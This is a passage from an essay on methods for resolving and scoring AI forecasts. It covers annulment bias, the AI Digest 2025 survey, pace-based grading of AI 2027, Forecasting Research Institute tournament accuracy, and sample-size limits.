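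Still, automated resolution saves a lot of time. Resolving a question by hand took 13 minutes on average, even with AI assistance, so the whole set would have taken about 325 hours. A sensible compromise is for a program to resolve every question and a person to check a random sample, every disagreement between agents, and every outcome that surprised the forecasters.

Even rare resolution mistakes affect scores. If a question is resolved wrongly, a 90% forecast that should have had a Brier score of 0.01 gets 0.81 instead. Two such mistakes in 100 questions raise the average by 0.016, about the difference between the two best models in the study, Gemini 3 Pro (0.134) and GPT-5 (0.149). The same mistakes affect every forecaster, so rankings are usually more reliable than the scores themselves. In this study, though, Gemini 3 Pro was both a forecaster and the main resolver. If it misread a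 question the same way both times, it would have looked more accurate than it was.

### When annulment distorts a record

A resolver should annul a question only when the rules give no answer. In the sample of 100, one question was annulled because a US government shutdown halted data collection, and two because sources did not publish the required figures. A question on whether OpenAI would raise its risk level for persuasion from "medium" to "high" was similarly dropped after the company removed persuasion from its list of risks in April 2025.

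Annulments that are unrelated to the outcomes only shorten a track record, but the record becomes misleading when one outcome leads to annulment more often than the other. For example, a forecaster who gives 70% to each of 100 events, of which 70 happen, has an average Brier score of 0.21. If the resolver annuls 20 of the 30 questions about events that didn't happen, perhaps because failed projects stop publishing figures, her score improves to 0.14. Because 88% of the remaining events happened, she also looks underconfident, although her forecasts are the same.

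Annulling questions about retired AI benchmarks probably biases scores in favour of forecasters who expected slow progress. Testers often retire a benchmark when the best models score near the top, so annulment removes many of the questions that forecasters who expected fast progress got right.

A grader can reduce the problem by listing the annulled questions with their forecasts and calculating the scores for "yes" and "no". For example, the median forecast on OpenAI's persuasion risk was 40%, which would have scored 0.36 if the question had resolved "yes" and 0.16 if it had resolved "no".

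Forecasters can also predict whether a question will be annulled. Gil describes Augur, a betting platform that sold contracts that paid out if a question turned out to be invalid. People could take a high price as a warning not to spend much effort on that question. But such contracts also reward people for writing bad questions, and scammers on an early version of Augur profited by writing invalid ones on purpose.

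### What 421 people expected of 2025

The persuasion question came from a survey by AI Digest, a website about AI developments, which asked 421 people to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. AI Digest recruited most respondents through its newsletter and its posts on X. Half of the respondents expected HLMI by 2030, so the group was not at all representative of AI researchers. Epoch AI compared the median forecasts with what happened.

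| Quantity at the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is a human expert's level) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
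| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The benchmark forecasts were about right overall. Two were almost exact, one was too high and two were too low. The largest error was on Cybench, where scores rose by 47 points and the median forecaster had expected 27. Some forecasters thought companies would withhold high hacking scores to avoid scrutiny.

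The outcomes themselves are uncertain. The RE-Bench figure comes from one model on five of the seven problems, and other models might have done better. Epoch AI first reported the OSWorld outcome as 66.3% and later revised it to 72.6%, which raised the forecasters' error from about 6 percentage points to about 13.

Forecasters underestimated revenue by almost half, partly because the survey used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024 as its starting value. A December figure would have been about $6.4 billion, but even tripling that gives only $19.2 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and it grew 4.8-fold. They overestimated the rise in public concern, which was slight.

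The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk levels in three other areas. The median forecasts were 60% for hacking, 65% for AI acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. All three happened, so the median forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. This score is weak evidence about the forecasters' skill, because one company decided all three outcomes.

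People who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast the benchmark results about as accurately as people who expected it later, so the survey gives no reason to trust one group's HLMI forecasts over the other's.

### Grading a scenario by its pace

*AI 2027* is harder to score because it is a story and gives no probability for most of its events. Lifland told AXRP that the authors tried to get the main points right but knew that many details were unlikely. He gave perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals that the story's AIs develop. Choosing the most likely event at every step would not have made the story realistic either. If a drastic event has a 3% chance of happening each month, it probably won't happen in any given month, but the chance of a full year without one is only 69%. Counting the story's wrong details therefore would not show whether its authors were good forecasters.

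*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) measures the pace of real progress relative to the AI 2027 scenario. A pace of 100% means that reality is keeping up with the scenario, and 50% means that it is moving half as fast. If a quantity takes six months to double in the scenario and nine months in reality, its pace is 6/9, or 67%. The paper puts the overall pace up to the end of 2025 at roughly 65%. The scenario's rapid takeoff begins about 21 months after its publication in April 2025. At 65% of the scenario's pace, takeoff would begin after 21 / 0.65, or about 32 months, in late 2027.

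This method is good for adjusting a scenario's dates, but it is a poor score, because the result depends heavily on choices the grader makes:

| Choice | Lower result | Higher result |
|---|---|---|
| Average the categories, or the individual predictions | 58–66% | 75–84% |
| Compare METR's 80% task horizon with the curve in the authors' original graph, or with a central curve from their model | 66% | 104% |
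| Grade company valuations in February 2026, or a few months later | 44% | About 100% |

Seven of the 15 individual predictions were about computing power, so the authors preferred to average the categories. This was reasonable, but it lowered the result a lot, and a grader should make such choices before seeing the outcomes. The original task-horizon graph contained an error, and the model's central curve may be the better guide to the future, but a score should use what the authors published. Valuations jump whenever a company raises money, so they are a bad measure of pace over a few months.

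The authors' lowest result was 17%, for how much AI speeds up AI research. In the comments on a post at Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, Kokotajlo explained that this speed-up had grown about as fast as they expected, but from a lower starting point than they had believed. In an invented example, a scenario has AI making research 30% faster at the start of a year and 60% faster at the end. The authors later learn that the real figure was 10% at the start, and it rises to 35% by the end. The speed-up has grown by 25 points instead of 30, or 83% of the predicted growth. But its pace is scored as 17%, because it has covered only 5 of the 30 points between the scenario's start and end.

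In August 2026 AI Futures Project raised its estimate to roughly 70–90%. Part of the increase may come from a change in method, because the group had dropped some old predictions. These included the benchmark scores for mid-2025, which were among the scenario's clear misses. The scenario predicted that SWE-bench Verified scores would reach 85% by then, but the best actual score was 74.5%. The group had also dropped predictions about computing power, which had mostly been on pace, so the net effect of the change is unclear. Grading the same period with both methods would have shown that effect.

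The authors made their largest error on public attention to AI, and afterwards they wondered whether they had picked the wrong survey question. They may have, but people grading their own forecasts are more likely to doubt a measure on which they did badly. Critics also have to choose a measure. Naam judges *AI 2027* by new data on real work inside OpenAI and Google, and by that measure the scenario greatly overestimated the length of tasks AI can complete.

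A good pace so far also can't confirm the scenario's most important claim, that an intelligence explosion will happen in 2027, because all the graded predictions are about earlier years.

### The tournament and the panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament is a stronger test, because its 169 participants gave probabilities in 2022 and had incentives to be accurate. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. There were 172 in all, on AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease. These are the probabilities that the two main groups gave to what happened in AI:

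| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| The score AI reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score AI reached on MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score AI reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

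Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. Over all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* suggests that one reason is that the experts also expected faster progress in climate technology, where they were further from the truth than the superforecasters. The experts predicted that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters predicted 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

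Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which such rules tend to predict well. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the individual forecasts, but no better than extending the trend. A forecaster's score therefore means little until the grader compares it with a simple rule's score.

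The institute wanted to learn whether people who forecast the near future well hold particular views about long-term risks, but the correlations between accuracy and beliefs about existential risk were all close to zero.

Its later panel also underestimated AI. The median forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) in 2026 was 14%, and GPT-5.2 soon reached 33%. The set has only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 solved five when the forecast implied about two. A model with a true solve rate of 14% would solve five or more about 5% of the time by luck, and the best of several such models would do so more often. The experts were probably too pessimistic, but a difference of three problems is weaker evidence of that than a gap of 19 percentage points makes it seem.

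The Forecasting Research Institute could report this error almost a year before the end of 2026. If the experts had been too optimistic, it would have had to wait until the year ended. Early grading has this bias whenever a question asks if something will happen *by* a date, because the question can resolve "yes" early but can't resolve "no" until the date passes. If a forecaster gives 30% to each of ten events and three happen by August, an early review may list three surprises even though she was calibrated. An early "yes" can also be premature. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster decided that AI had already disproved a prediction that it could not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year, then found the case more ambiguous than expected.

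### How many outcomes it takes

A few good or bad outcomes are weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. If one forecaster gives 70% to each of 20 independent events, another gives 60%, and the true chance of each is 70%, the second forecaster still gets the better Brier score 23% of the time and ties another 16% of the time.

To tell a true success rate of 70% from one of 60%, the number of independent questions needed is about

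*n* = ((*z*₁√(0.6 × 0.4) + *z*₂√(0.7 × 0.3)) / 0.1)².

Here *z*₁ sets the risk of a false alarm and *z*₂ sets the chance of detecting a real difference. For an 80% chance of detection, *z*₂ is 0.84. For a 5% risk of a false alarm, *z*₁ is 1.645 if the grader tests only whether the rate is higher than 60%, and she needs about 140 questions. If she tests for a difference in either direction, *z*₁ is 1.96 and she needs about 180.

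Questions about AI are rarely independent. One strong model can push up several benchmarks, company revenue and METR's task horizon at once, and a slow year can hold all of them back. If every pair of outcomes has a correlation of *ρ*, then *n* questions are worth only

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With a correlation of just 0.1, 180 questions are worth between nine and ten. Adding more questions of the same kind can never bring that above ten. So a forecaster who did well on 50 AI questions in 2025 may mostly have been right about one thing, which is how fast AI would improve that year. Her record needs to cover several years, preferably including some in which progress slowed down.

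### What a grader should publish

A grader should publish enough for someone else to repeat the grading:

- the original wording and the dated forecast for every question, including the ones that are annulled or still open;
- each outcome, with a saved copy of the source and a reason for any close call;
- who decided the outcomes, and whether they had a stake in them;
- the score of a simple rule, such as no change, on the same questions;
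- which questions are likely to succeed or fail together;
- any change in method since the last grading, with the result under both methods.

Probabilistic forecasts also need a numerical score rather than a true-or-false grade. *2025 in AI predictions*, a review of public forecasts, includes one that gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in 2025. None did, and the review marks the prediction "False", but a Brier score of 0.36 would describe the miss better. No grading method can fix a prediction as vague as Elon Musk's claim that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year". The review rates it "mostly false" and notes that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to judge.

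### Resolving and scoring the 32-hour question

| Item | Arrangement |
|---|---|
| Resolver | A named person who has not forecast on the question and does not work for METR or an AI company, with a named deputy |
| Program | Searches METR's site every week and flags possible figures, but does not decide |
| Evidence | Copies of METR's tracker, posts and data files, saved at the deadline |
| Objections | Anyone may object within 14 days of the provisional answer; the resolver then gives a final answer with reasons |
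| Scores | The Brier score of the first forecast, and the average over every day until the deadline |

A person should decide how the forecast resolves, because two of the rules need judgement. One depends on whether METR has disowned a figure or only given a general warning, and the other on which of several figures was calculated by counting cheating as failure.

The forecaster's first answer, 60%, will score 0.16 if the outcome is "yes" and 0.36 if it is "no". The daily average also takes her updates into account. If she changed nothing after the two invented log entries in December, her forecast would have been 60% for 10 days, 79% for three and 75% for 199. Her average would then be 0.07 for "yes" and 0.55 for "no".

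Neither score will be strong evidence about her skill. If a rival had said 40%, a "yes" would be only 1.5 times as probable under her forecast as under the rival's, and a "no" would favour the rival by the same factor.
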